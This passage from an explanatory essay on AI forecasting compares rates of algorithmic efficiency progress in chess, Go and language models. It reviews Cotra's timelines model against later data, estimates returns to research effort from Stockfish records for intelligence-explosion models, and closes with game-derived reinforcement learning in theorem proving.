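| Chess | 2021–2024 | Stockfish 17 in one-minute games | Running | 10 months |
| Image recognition, later estimate | To 2022 | Many accuracy levels | Training | 9 months |
| Language models | 2012–2023 | Fixed loss | Training | 8 months |
| Translation | 2014–2017 | 2014 system | Training | 6 months |
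| Language models | To 2025 | Fixed score on combined tests | Training | 4.6 months |
| Go with self-play | About a year from 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Training | 4 months |

Rates from games fall near both ends of the range. Chess engines improved at about the pace of solvers, and self-play programs at about the pace of other neural networks, so the method seems to predict the rate better than whether the task is a game. A likely reason neural networks improved faster is that they attracted a surge of money and researchers during these same years. The difference between training and running probably doesn't explain the gap, since the compute needed to run image classifiers fell about as fast as the compute needed to train them.

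### Prices and recent progress

Prices have fallen faster than compute requirements. Genewein and colleagues report that the price of reaching a fixed test score through a developer's paid service has dropped 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023 in one study and 13-fold in another, from Epoch AI. These drops partly reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, quotes the first study as finding that algorithms alone account for about a threefold drop a year.

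Hernandez and Brown report that in a public contest, the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184-fold in under a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold over several years, so most of the savings must have come from cheaper computing and from keeping the chips busier. A modeller who entered a price trend as $g_a$ would count hardware improvements twice, because $g_c$ already includes them.

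Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter gives tenfold a year as its best guess for the current rate of software progress, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The guess includes post-training, the stages after text prediction in which models learn, for example, to reason at length before answering. Early reasoning models matched the scores of ordinary ones on some tests with about a tenth of the training compute. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that reasoning models need much more compute to run, so part of that saving moves computation from training to use.

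Developers know their own training compute, which outsiders have to estimate. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. According to Ho and colleagues, added compute contributed more between 2012 and 2023. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP in training, and Kaplan thinks public estimates of their compute are typically too high. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models by more than that of older ones, they have also underestimated recent gains in efficiency.

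Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A halving time measured at fixed loss, such as the 8 months for 2012 to 2023, therefore leaves out any gains from that stage.

### Does the pattern from chess recur?

Modern chess software matched the 1995 champion with about 50 times less compute. Its advantage at modern strength is much larger but has not been measured. Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can train an old design at several sizes and see how quickly it falls behind newer ones as size increases.

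Gundlach and colleagues did this with LSTMs, early-style Transformers and modern Transformers, using small models of about 2 to 30 million parameters. They subtracted an estimated minimum loss that no model can beat. The remaining loss, $\ell$, fell with training compute $C$ roughly as $\ell = aC^{-p}$, where $a$ and $p$ depend on the design. The compute needed to reach a given $\ell$ is then $(a/\ell)^{1/p}$, and the saving from a new design is

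$$s(\ell) = \frac{(a_{\text{old}}/\ell)^{1/p_{\text{old}}}}{(a_{\text{new}}/\ell)^{1/p_{\text{new}}}} \propto \ell^{-(1/p_{\text{old}} - 1/p_{\text{new}})}$$

This is the ratio $s(L)$ from chess, with loss in place of playing strength. The saving is the same at every level of loss if the two designs have the same $p$, but grows as the target loss falls if the new design has a higher $p$.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers raised $p$, which is why the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, but most changes to Transformers since 2017 left $p$ almost unchanged. The curves imply a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023 when extended to 2023 training budgets of about $10^{22}$ FLOP, which corresponds to a halving time of 11 months. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain over the same years could be only about 20-fold, a halving time of two and a half years. The gap between these rates is much like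 the gap between the fast and slow rates in chess.

The large figure is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have done better at large sizes. Records of published models also leave it unclear whether the saving depends on scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their equation in which the exponents differ or change over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well as the version they chose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that the saving is the same at every scale, for lack of data to test this.

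Two changes produced 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to Transformers and the discovery, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Progress in language models may therefore be closer to progress in Go, which had occasional changes of method, than to progress in chess, which accumulated small tricks. In one case, Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9-fold from small tricks in language models, where multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. This is a reason to distrust similar multiplication for KataGo.

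If savings depend on the target, the measured rate also depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of larger and larger models that all use the same recent design, mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each piece of text. Compared with LSTMs, the models seem to become 63% more efficient every year, even though nobody has invented anything new. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they are always about twice as efficient, so the yearly gain is zero.

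A compute-requirement model therefore needs a rate with the same baseline as its requirement $R$. If $R$ describes what a Transformer would need, it already includes the saving from replacing LSTMs. Excluding that saving reduces the 3,360-fold gain to about tenfold. A tenfold gain over the six years from 2017 to 2023 implies a halving time of about 22 months, close to the 19 months for recent versions of Stockfish. However, the tenfold figure omits improvements in data and post-training, which may be the larger part of recent progress.

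*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured the contribution of data by training combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold in six years, a halving time of 13 months. The designs alone give a halving time of 3.2 years, about as slow as chess software at its old level.

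The compute saved by better data may shrink as the target performance rises, unlike the savings in chess. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They tested only small models on fairly easy questions, so this remains a guess.

Recent experience also suggests that scale can't explain every gain. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considered better data the more likely explanation. The chess pattern seems to recur when a new design replaces an old one, but applying it to every source of efficiency would be a mistake.

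### Closing a thousandfold gap

Suppose transformative AI needs 1,000 times more effective compute than the largest project has today. With $\ln(1{,}000) \approx 6.9$ in the waiting-time formula, the rates give these results in years:

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Physical compute triples every year | Physical compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Chess at the 1995 level: halving every 3.7 years | 5.4 | 37 |
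| Chess at a recent level: halving every 19 months | 4.5 | 16 |
| Language models, 2012–2023: halving every 8 months | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| Language models to 2025: sixfold a year | 2.4 | 3.9 |

If physical compute triples every year, switching from the fastest efficiency rate to the slowest delays the forecast date by only three years. Even with the six-year halving time from linear programming, the wait would be 5.7 years. If physical compute stops growing, the same switch moves the date by more than three decades. The largest single gap in that case, 21 years, is between the two chess rates. Choosing the wrong target level within chess would therefore cause a larger error than using the recent chess rate in place of the 8-month halving time from language models.

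The second column also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing. All four rates come from periods when compute was growing, and some of the measured savings may have appeared only because newer systems were larger.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how large the correction might be. A company trains a model on $10^{25}$ FLOP one year and a better one on $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP the next. Matching the second model with the first year's methods would have taken $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the company records a gain of about 3.3 times. If it had tried the new methods at the old scale of $10^{25}$ FLOP, it would have found a gain of only 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over such short intervals, and that the bias is therefore small.

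In the thousandfold example, if compute doesn't grow, the wait is 5.7 years with a gain of 3.3-fold a year and 7.5 years with a gain of 2.5-fold. The bias could be much larger for a rate measured over a decade against an obsolete design, because training budgets grew by many orders of magnitude during that time. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute, which would show how much of their recent progress could continue without larger training runs.

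## What happened when a forecast took its rate from narrow tasks?

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's forecast assumed that the compute needed to train transformative AI would fall about 1.3-fold a year. In later measurements of language models, the rate was about 3-fold a year. That difference is a large part of why the forecast's central date, in the 2050s, now looks too late. Cotra's choice of rate had very little to do with chess or Go, though it is close to the rate for older chess programs.

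### How Cotra chose the rate

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, a halving time of 16 months for image recognition, and also cited their 13-month figure for mixed-integer programming. Cotra began the section on algorithmic progress, which Astral Codex Ten reprints, by acknowledging "very little research" on these trends and less time spent on them than on any other main part of the model. Cotra also described the quantitative estimates as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report.

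The forecast drew on evidence from games through Grace's survey of six domains, which included chess and Go. Cotra knew of no other paper that tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, but chose not to examine it in detail because Grace had written most of it before the deep learning boom and its results were hard to convert into compute for a fixed task. Paul Christiano, an adviser who later offered the prizes for chess comparisons, knew the survey and thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months across all six domains. Cotra used that combined range, rather than separate figures for chess and Go, as a second reference point beside the AlexNet figure.

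If the chess and Go data influenced the forecast at all, it was toward slower progress. Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, then better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every 18 to 36 months. Grace's chess and Go data imply halving times of roughly 24 to 37 months, toward the slow end of Christiano's range.

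Cotra then assumed that progress on a transformative task would be slower still, for two reasons. Large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could measure its compute requirement and try to lower it. Progress would have to come through proxies, for example if a better design for image classifiers also reduced the compute needed to train a transformative model. Such a model might also need progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

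Cotra gave no formula for the effect of having several problems, but a simple one shows how large it could be. Suppose the total requirement $R$ is a sum of parts $R_i$, and the compute needed for each part falls at its own continuous rate $g_i$. Then

$$-\frac{\dot R}{R} = \sum_i \frac{R_i}{R}\, g_i$$

The overall rate is an average of the separate rates, weighted by each part's share of the compute still needed. Parts that improve quickly soon make up little of that compute, so the overall rate approaches that of the slowest part. If two parts start out needing equal compute, and one's requirement falls 3-fold every year while the other's falls 1.3-fold, the total falls only about 7-fold in five years, or 1.5-fold a year. This argument is much weaker if the same improvements help with every part.

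Cotra saw "massive room for judgment" in how far to slow the rate, and expected some readers to prefer a faster one. The final values differed between six hypotheses about how much computation training would take:

| Basis for the requirement | Central estimate in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Most that better methods could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | $10^{28}$ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
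| Brain-like network, short tasks | $10^{31}$ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-like network, medium-length tasks | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-like network, long tasks | $10^{38}$ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| All the computation in animal brains during evolution | $10^{41}$ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

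These halving times correspond to gains of 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year. They overlap with the halving times for old chess programs, such as 3.3 years for Crafty. A forecaster who had used only Grace's chess data would have entered almost the same rate.

### What later data showed

In February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared these assumptions with later data. He took the numbers from John Crox, who in 2025 had checked Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model against measurements by Epoch AI.

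According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 3.0, and more physical compute contributed the rest. On a logarithmic scale, the error about algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall. Crox's own review gives a wider gap for Davidson's model, with about 2.5-fold growth assumed and 12-fold measured. On those figures, the error about algorithms accounts for a little over half of the shortfall.

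The 3-fold rate comes from Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time for language models. Even the slow end of their 95% interval, about 1.8-fold a year, is faster than Cotra's figure. If Parker Whitfill is right that the study overstates progress, the rate could, in the extreme case, be below Cotra's. However, later estimates are higher, at 6- and 10-fold a year, so Cotra's figure was probably too low for language models.

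Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, so the effect on the forecast date is less simple than Alexander's retrospective suggests. Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 instead of 2043 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's first change was faster growth in effective compute, from hardware and spending as well as algorithms, which moved the date of full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. The second was to cut the compute requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, because Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This cut alone gave 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. Averaged over a range of scenarios, the date was 2030. Crox called the cut the more debatable change, and it brought the date forward at least as much as the faster growth did.

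The waiting-time formula gives a rough idea of how much the algorithmic rate matters on its own. Alexander describes the gap in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant rates, starting in 2020, the waits are:

| Growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year, as assumed | 21.6 |
| 8.3-fold, with only the algorithmic rate corrected | 13.0 |
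| 10.7-fold, with everything corrected | 11.7 |

This supports Alexander's view that correcting one parameter would have brought the forecast close to current expectations, but only if Cotra's ceilings on efficiency gains also rise. Efficiency that tripled every year for thirteen years would grow more than a million-fold, but Cotra allowed at most 100,000-fold. In the hypotheses with a 100-fold ceiling, efficiency would reach it in just over four years at that rate.

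Cotra had called the forecasts for algorithms, compute prices and spending "much more tentative and unstable" than the estimates of how much compute would be required. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that the model still used a single guess for each. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research made the same criticism with two more years of data, and correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than the model assumed. Using one fixed rate leaves out the chance that progress is twice as fast. Partly as a result, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now consider most likely.

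Like Cotra, other forecasters expected slower progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, supplied some of the inputs to Cotra's model. With their numbers, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Their median estimate without the model was 3.75%. But by 2022, Cotra's median forecast had moved from about 2050 to 2040.

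### Was it wrong to slow the rate down?

For language models, the adjustment clearly moved the algorithmic rate in the wrong direction, but it caused less than a third of the error in that rate. Without the adjustment, the AlexNet result would have given 1.7-fold a year, still well short of 3-fold. Even the 13-month end of Christiano's range gives only 1.9-fold.

Hernandez and Brown's paper also had faster rates, equivalent to 4-fold a year for translation and 8-fold a year for self-play Go. Cotra had good reason to prefer the image series, which had more data points and covered seven years. Some comparisons in classical chess suggested progress slower than 1.3-fold a year, while AlphaZero suggested progress much faster than 3-fold. A forecaster who gave weight to both would have used a much wider range, though games would not have revealed the right rate either.

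Alexander blames the choice of target. AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the large savings, while many remained at the frontier. This explanation fits the evidence from image classifiers and chess, where harder targets showed faster progress. It fits the 3-fold figure less well, because Ho and colleagues' equation assumes the same yearly saving at every level of performance. Language models also attracted far more money and researchers after 2020, which would have sped up progress at any target.

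Cotra's point about direct optimization remains untested. The 3-fold and 6-fold rates come from text prediction and test scores, and laboratories worked hard to improve both. If Cotra was right that such measures improve faster than the ability to do transformative work, 3-fold is too high for a compute-requirement model, just as Cotra thought 1.7-fold was. The data show that Cotra started from too low a rate, but we can't use them to work out how much to reduce the new one.

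The worry about independent problems has held up less well, at least for language and vision. Researchers have used the Transformer for both, so many improvements to it help with both. Measurements of language models provide no evidence that these improvements also help with motor control.

Applying Cotra's cautious adjustment to the 8-month halving time for language models would not restore the original date. The adjustment roughly doubled the original halving time, from 16 months to a little over two and a half years. Doubling 8 months gives only 16. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude would then take about 15 years to close, instead of just under 12 without the adjustment.

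### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that no halving time could predict how the compute needed for transformative AI would fall, as Cotra's model required, because he expected transformative AI to come from a new kind of method. Alexander compares this to aviation. Nobody could build an airplane in 1900, but people could by 1920, and a gradual fall in costs describes that change poorly.

Cotra had allowed for this possibility by separating steady, incremental progress from breakthroughs that would make an impossible training task feasible. The halving times describe only incremental progress. Davidson's model leaves out breakthroughs. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that asked Cotra for the original report, says in its summary of the model that developers reach human-level AI by improving and scaling current methods, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms".

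So far, progress has looked more like what Cotra assumed. In February 2026, Alexander found no change of paradigm since the forecast. The largest departure from trend came in 2024, when developers began training models to use much more compute while answering, but he considered it too small to count as a new paradigm. Still, six years of steady progress with one family of methods is weak evidence about what happens when those methods stop improving. The measured rates also include an earlier change of method, the switch to Transformers in 2017. A trend fitted afterward can include the gains from such a change, but extending it assumes that more changes will arrive when they are needed.

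Yudkowsky also argued that dates in the 2050s were too late, whichever methods produced transformative AI. If existing methods were going to take that long, he reasoned, the many people searching for a better approach would probably find one sooner. Alexander thinks this reasoning held up, even though existing methods were the ones that progressed quickly. The argument implies that a forecast based on existing methods is closer to a latest plausible date than to a central estimate, provided that physical compute keeps growing as expected.

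### Where current models get their rates

Recent models still take their rates from narrow tasks, but from different ones. *GATE* cites halving times of 9 to 16 months for image recognition and language. It starts with efficiency growing at a continuous rate of 70% a year, so the compute needed halves about every 12 months. Growth then slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling, which is 10,000-fold in the paper's list of default values and 100,000-fold in its explanation of them. The ceiling is also based partly on narrow tasks, because image and language models had already gained about 10,000-fold since 2014 and another 10,000-fold seemed reasonable.

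*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model and GATE both used Cotra's method to set the compute requirement. GATE's default is $10^{36.5}$ FLOP. Cotra estimated the requirement for 2020 methods, but GATE counts efficiency gains from 2025. Unless someone adjusts for this, the calculation leaves out five years of progress, or about a 33-fold gain in efficiency at GATE's own starting rate.

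Genewein and colleagues base their 3-fold rate on image recognition and say that language models show similar or perhaps faster gains. The image results they cite show somewhat slower gains, 1.7-fold a year for AlexNet and 2.5-fold in the later analysis, so the language data support the figure better. They treat paradigm changes as a separate path to more capable AI and leave them out of the growth rate.

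Neither model uses a halving time from chess or Go. In GATE, chess affects only how the rate changes after the start. GATE anchors $\lambda$, the exponent on research effort, weakly to an estimate of 0.4 from Stockfish because the data were by far the best available. It scales this down to 0.14 to convert research labor into money, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by about 10%. It uses the same value for computer hardware, although a chess program provides no direct evidence about hardware progress. The Stockfish estimate has no effect on the 70% starting rate because GATE sets another constant to match that rate.

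GATE also sets the returns to research effort at 1.25, a figure that comes partly from computer chess. Davidson's model uses the same value, and Crox kept it when correcting the forecast. To reproduce the 3-fold rate, Crox instead raised the growth of research effort from roughly 20% a year to 2.4-fold a year, since $2.4^{1.25} \approx 3$. On that account, Davidson underestimated how fast the field would grow and may have been right about the returns. But the match with the 3-fold rate is not evidence that 1.25 is correct, because Crox chose 2.4 to produce it.

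## What does chess show about returns to research effort?

The best chess data suggest that doubling research effort eventually makes a program about 1.8 times as efficient. That is just below the doubling in efficiency needed for progress to speed up rather than slow down in models where AI does the research. But the estimate comes from one program, Stockfish, and is less certain than its published margin of error suggests.

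### Replacing the calendar with effort

A forecast with a fixed halving time ignores how many people are working on the problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that headcount at leading AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. At that pace, a laboratory of a thousand people would employ everyone on Earth in under twenty years, so the growth has to slow. But if AI systems start to do the research themselves, effort could grow even faster. Either way, a modeller needs a rule that connects progress to effort.

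The usual rule, which GATE also uses, comes from the economist Charles Jones. With $A$ for efficiency and $E$ for research effort,

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\theta$ is again a constant, and $\beta$ ($\phi$ in GATE) sets how much harder progress gets as efficiency rises. If $\beta = 0.5$, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth that the same effort produces. The exponent on effort, $\lambda$, is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.

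The returns to research effort are $r = \lambda/\beta$, and efficiency eventually grows $r$ times as fast as effort. If efficiency and effort grow at steady rates $g_A$ and $g_E$, the left side of the equation is constant, so the right side must be constant too. That requires $\beta g_A = \lambda g_E$, or $g_A = r g_E$. A field can take a long time to reach this steady growth.

### When AI does the research

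Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers what happens once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Every gain in efficiency allows the same chips to run more AI researchers, so $E = cA$, where $c$ is the stock of compute. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

If $r$ is above 1, $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and the growth rate increases as efficiency rises. In the equation, efficiency then becomes infinite in a finite time, though physical limits would prevent this in practice. The growth rate falls if $r$ is below 1 and stays constant if $r$ is exactly 1.

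Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so one researcher needs two months. Each doubling also doubles the number of researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next two doublings take 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the next two take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the whole infinite series of doublings would take eight months. These cases correspond to $r$ of about 0.63 and 1.7.

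### The Stockfish estimate

Chess is one of the few fields with detailed records of progress and effort. For *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho collected 255 estimates of Stockfish's efficiency between 2013 and 2024, converted from Elo. On the recommendation of a major contributor to Stockfish, they measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where its developers try out proposed changes.

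They then fitted a version of Jones's equation that allows for random variation, including occasional large jumps. The best fit had $\beta \approx 0.48$ and $\lambda \approx 0.39$, which gives $r \approx 0.83$ with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are roughly normal, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the true $r$ is above 1.

The chess data provide some evidence that research effort matters. A model in which effort has no effect fitted significantly worse ($p \approx 0.004$). When Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho fitted both models to the first 80% of the data, the model with effort assigned the remaining 20% about 16 times the probability that the other did. They still considered this weaker evidence than they would like. They could not find similar evidence in data on US productivity, because the number of researchers had risen almost in step with productivity. As a result, 67 years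 of data were about as informative as three independent observations for estimating $\beta$ and $\lambda$ separately.

A simpler method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its tests 23%, so this method gives $r \approx 2.4$, almost three times the fitted value. The division is only valid for steady growth. With $r = 0.83$, steady growth in efficiency would have been about 19% a year, far below the actual 55%. In the fitted equation, any excess over the steady rate fades slowly, eventually halving only about every eight years, so eleven years of data are too few for it to disappear. The division therefore attributes gains to growing effort that would have come even if effort had stayed constant.

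An $r$ slightly below 1 would not stop automated research. With the Stockfish exponents, each doubling of efficiency takes about 6% longer than the last. A thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, takes about 13 times as long as the first doubling, compared with 10 times if the growth rate stayed constant. Forethought leaves out duplicated work, and this omission makes the slowdown steeper, but it still finds that progress could be fast. If the first doubling took a month and $r$ were 0.7, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in a little under a year.

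### Weaknesses in the estimate

The conversion from Elo to compute may be the largest problem. Changing the study's constant from 143 to $C$ multiplies every logarithm of efficiency, and therefore $r$, by $143/C$. The constant of 105 from Stockfish's match with eightfold time odds would give $r \approx 1.12$, and the constant of 210 from ten-second games would give $r \approx 0.56$. The same Elo gains and tests can therefore put chess on either side of the threshold. The standard error of 0.15 does not include this uncertainty.

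The measure of effort also poorly matches the scenario in which AI does the research. Fishtest counts experiments run on computers, not people or ideas. The project can run more tests by adding computers, even if no more programmers join. But in Epoch AI's scenario, the number of chips is fixed and only the number of AI researchers grows. A more efficient Stockfish doesn't much reduce the compute needed for testing, because the test games are played under time limits.

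Suppose that research effort combines computing for experiments, $K$, with researchers' labor, $L$, as $E = K^{\kappa}L^{1-\kappa}$. If $K$ is fixed and $L$ grows with efficiency, progress speeds up only when $(1-\kappa)r$ is above 1, which requires $r$ to be above 2 if the two inputs have equal weight. Epoch AI acknowledges that its simple model overstates the case for runaway progress if experiments keep needing as much compute as before. It also allows that software progress may depend on better hardware, as Carl Shulman argued.

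A record of the money or hours that people put into chess engines would help in estimating returns to research effort. Christiano offered a small prize for one in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Researchers would still have to decide whose work counts. *Estimating Idea Production* notes that one could reasonably count either only the people who build leading chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the smaller group often grows much faster, so counting only that group would lower the estimated returns.

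Effort may also respond to progress. The data will make testing look more productive than it is if developers run more tests when improvements are easy to find, and less productive than it is if they run more when they are stuck. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that affects progress only through effort, but the study found nothing suitable.

Stockfish's performance jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The fitted model allows for jumps, but its simulated histories rarely include one that large. Fishtest's count also leaves out the machine learning research that made the network possible. Christiano warned that counting anything learned with large computers could greatly overstate the returns to human research.

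### Do returns carry over when techniques do not?

A commenter on Christiano's post who knew Go programs argued that experiments with old search programs would reveal little about recent progress in Go, because most of it had come from neural networks, which new hardware had made practical. The commenter said that KataGo could reach a strong amateur rank on a single processor core while considering only one continuation per move, which old programs could not do even on large clusters.

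Christiano replied that the returns could be similar even if the techniques differed. Better tree search does not help design a neural network. But if doubling research effort doubled performance in several unrelated fields, that would be evidence that it might do the same for neural networks. If such returns were rare, he would doubt that they would last in neural networks, even after seeing them there over the first few orders of magnitude.

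Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also estimated returns in four other fields. The chess interval in this table assumes normal errors.

| Field | What improved | Efficiency data | Estimate of $r$ | 90% interval | $r$ from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Compute to run | 255 estimates | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | Compute to run | One average rate | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
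| Computer vision | Compute to train | One average rate | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of play needed | One average rate | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | Compute to run | One average rate | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |

The four other estimates each rest on a single average rate of progress, with effort measured by the number of people publishing in the field. With so little data, the study had to start with a broad range of plausible values for $r$, centered on 1, and see how far one observation narrowed it. One observation is too few to check how well the equation fits a field. The SAT estimate also depends on the two-year halving time. With the slower figure of four and a half years, dividing the growth rates would give about 1.9 instead of 4.17.

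Even so, the figures give Christiano's argument some support. Efficiency improved more than eight times as fast in computer vision as in linear programming, but the number of authors also grew much faster, by about 64% a year compared with 7%. Dividing efficiency growth by author growth gives almost the same returns for both fields. A forecaster who knew how fast the vision field was growing could therefore have predicted its progress well using the returns from linear programming, but would have been badly wrong using linear programming's rate of improvement. This is only one pair of fields, though, and the growth in authors may have been as much a result of progress as a cause of it.

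Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because it has the best data, and calls it weak evidence against runaway progress if AI research resembles work on chess engines. The chess data also measure how efficiently programs run, which matters because the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run them. The vision data measure training efficiency instead, and the reinforcement learning data measure how efficiently systems learn from experience.

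The choice between the chess and vision estimates matters even if people keep doing the research. Suppose effort grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year and efficiency is already growing steadily. Over ten years, efficiency then rises by

$$e^{0.83 \times 0.2 \times 10} \approx 5 \qquad \text{or} \qquad e^{1.44 \times 0.2 \times 10} \approx 18$$

The first figure uses the chess returns and implies a halving time of about 4.2 years, while the second uses the vision returns and implies about 2.4 years. If effort instead grew as fast as recent headcount at AI laboratories, the halving times would be about 12 and 7 months. The growth of effort makes more difference here than the choice of field. If hiring slowed to 20% a year, a forecast that assumed the recent halving time would continue would eventually be far too optimistic, whichever value of $r$ was right.

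### Chess in later estimates

Later work has mostly moved away from the chess figure. Forethought lists it, rounded to 0.8, but considers image recognition more relevant to advanced AI. It then raises its estimates to account for improvements that efficiency data don't capture. Methods applied after training could raise $r$ by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Its best guess is then about 1 to 4, which it reduces to 0.5 to 2 because fixed hardware would limit experiments.

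The same adjustments would raise the chess figure to as much as 3.2 and then cut it to 1.6. They change the estimate more than the choice between chess and vision does, and they depend largely on judgment.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill returned to the question for Epoch AI in 2025, estimating $r$ for fields of AI and calling for experiments to replace the poor historical data. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields, not including chess. If $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. With the chess value, progress would gradually slow after the initial boost from automation. Chan and colleagues stress the substantial uncertainty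 and ask for data on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running automated researchers.

Tadepalli compares the published estimates and adds a new one of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Chess has the lowest central estimate in the comparison and the narrowest interval, from 0.53 to 1.12. The chess estimate is less precise than this interval suggests, because the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the Elo conversion.

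The new estimate comes from dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research staff. The same method gave almost three times the fitted value for Stockfish, because Stockfish was improving faster than its steady rate. For AI, the method could instead give too low a value, because progress can lag behind its steady rate after a sudden rise in hiring.

Tadepalli also argues that runaway progress requires both an $r$ above 1 and AI taking over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough that they don't slow it down. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. Chess provides evidence only about efficiency, because an engine that chooses its own moves leaves no human tasks to take over.

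## How far have methods from games carried into other work?

Many language models now learn mathematics and programming in much the way AlphaZero learned chess. The model makes an attempt, a computer scores it, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This works best where a computer can check the result, and the most impressive results of 2026 came in mathematics. But the evidence that the methods have spread is much stronger than the evidence that the rates of efficiency improvement have, because nobody seems to have measured how fast the compute needed is falling in each field.

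### Proof checkers and tests as referees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its compiler checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. A language model can therefore submit a proof and receive a reward of 1 or 0 without a mathematician checking it. For code, the usual check is to run it on a set of inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones.

DeepMind's AlphaProof used this kind of check in the AlphaZero loop, searching for steps in a Lean proof instead of moves on a board. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. DeepMind had first used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean for AlphaProof to practice on.

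Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 dropped the search used in game-playing AI. The model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, a program compares the final answer with a known one, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPIRAL* that experts still have to collect the problems and design the checks for each new field.

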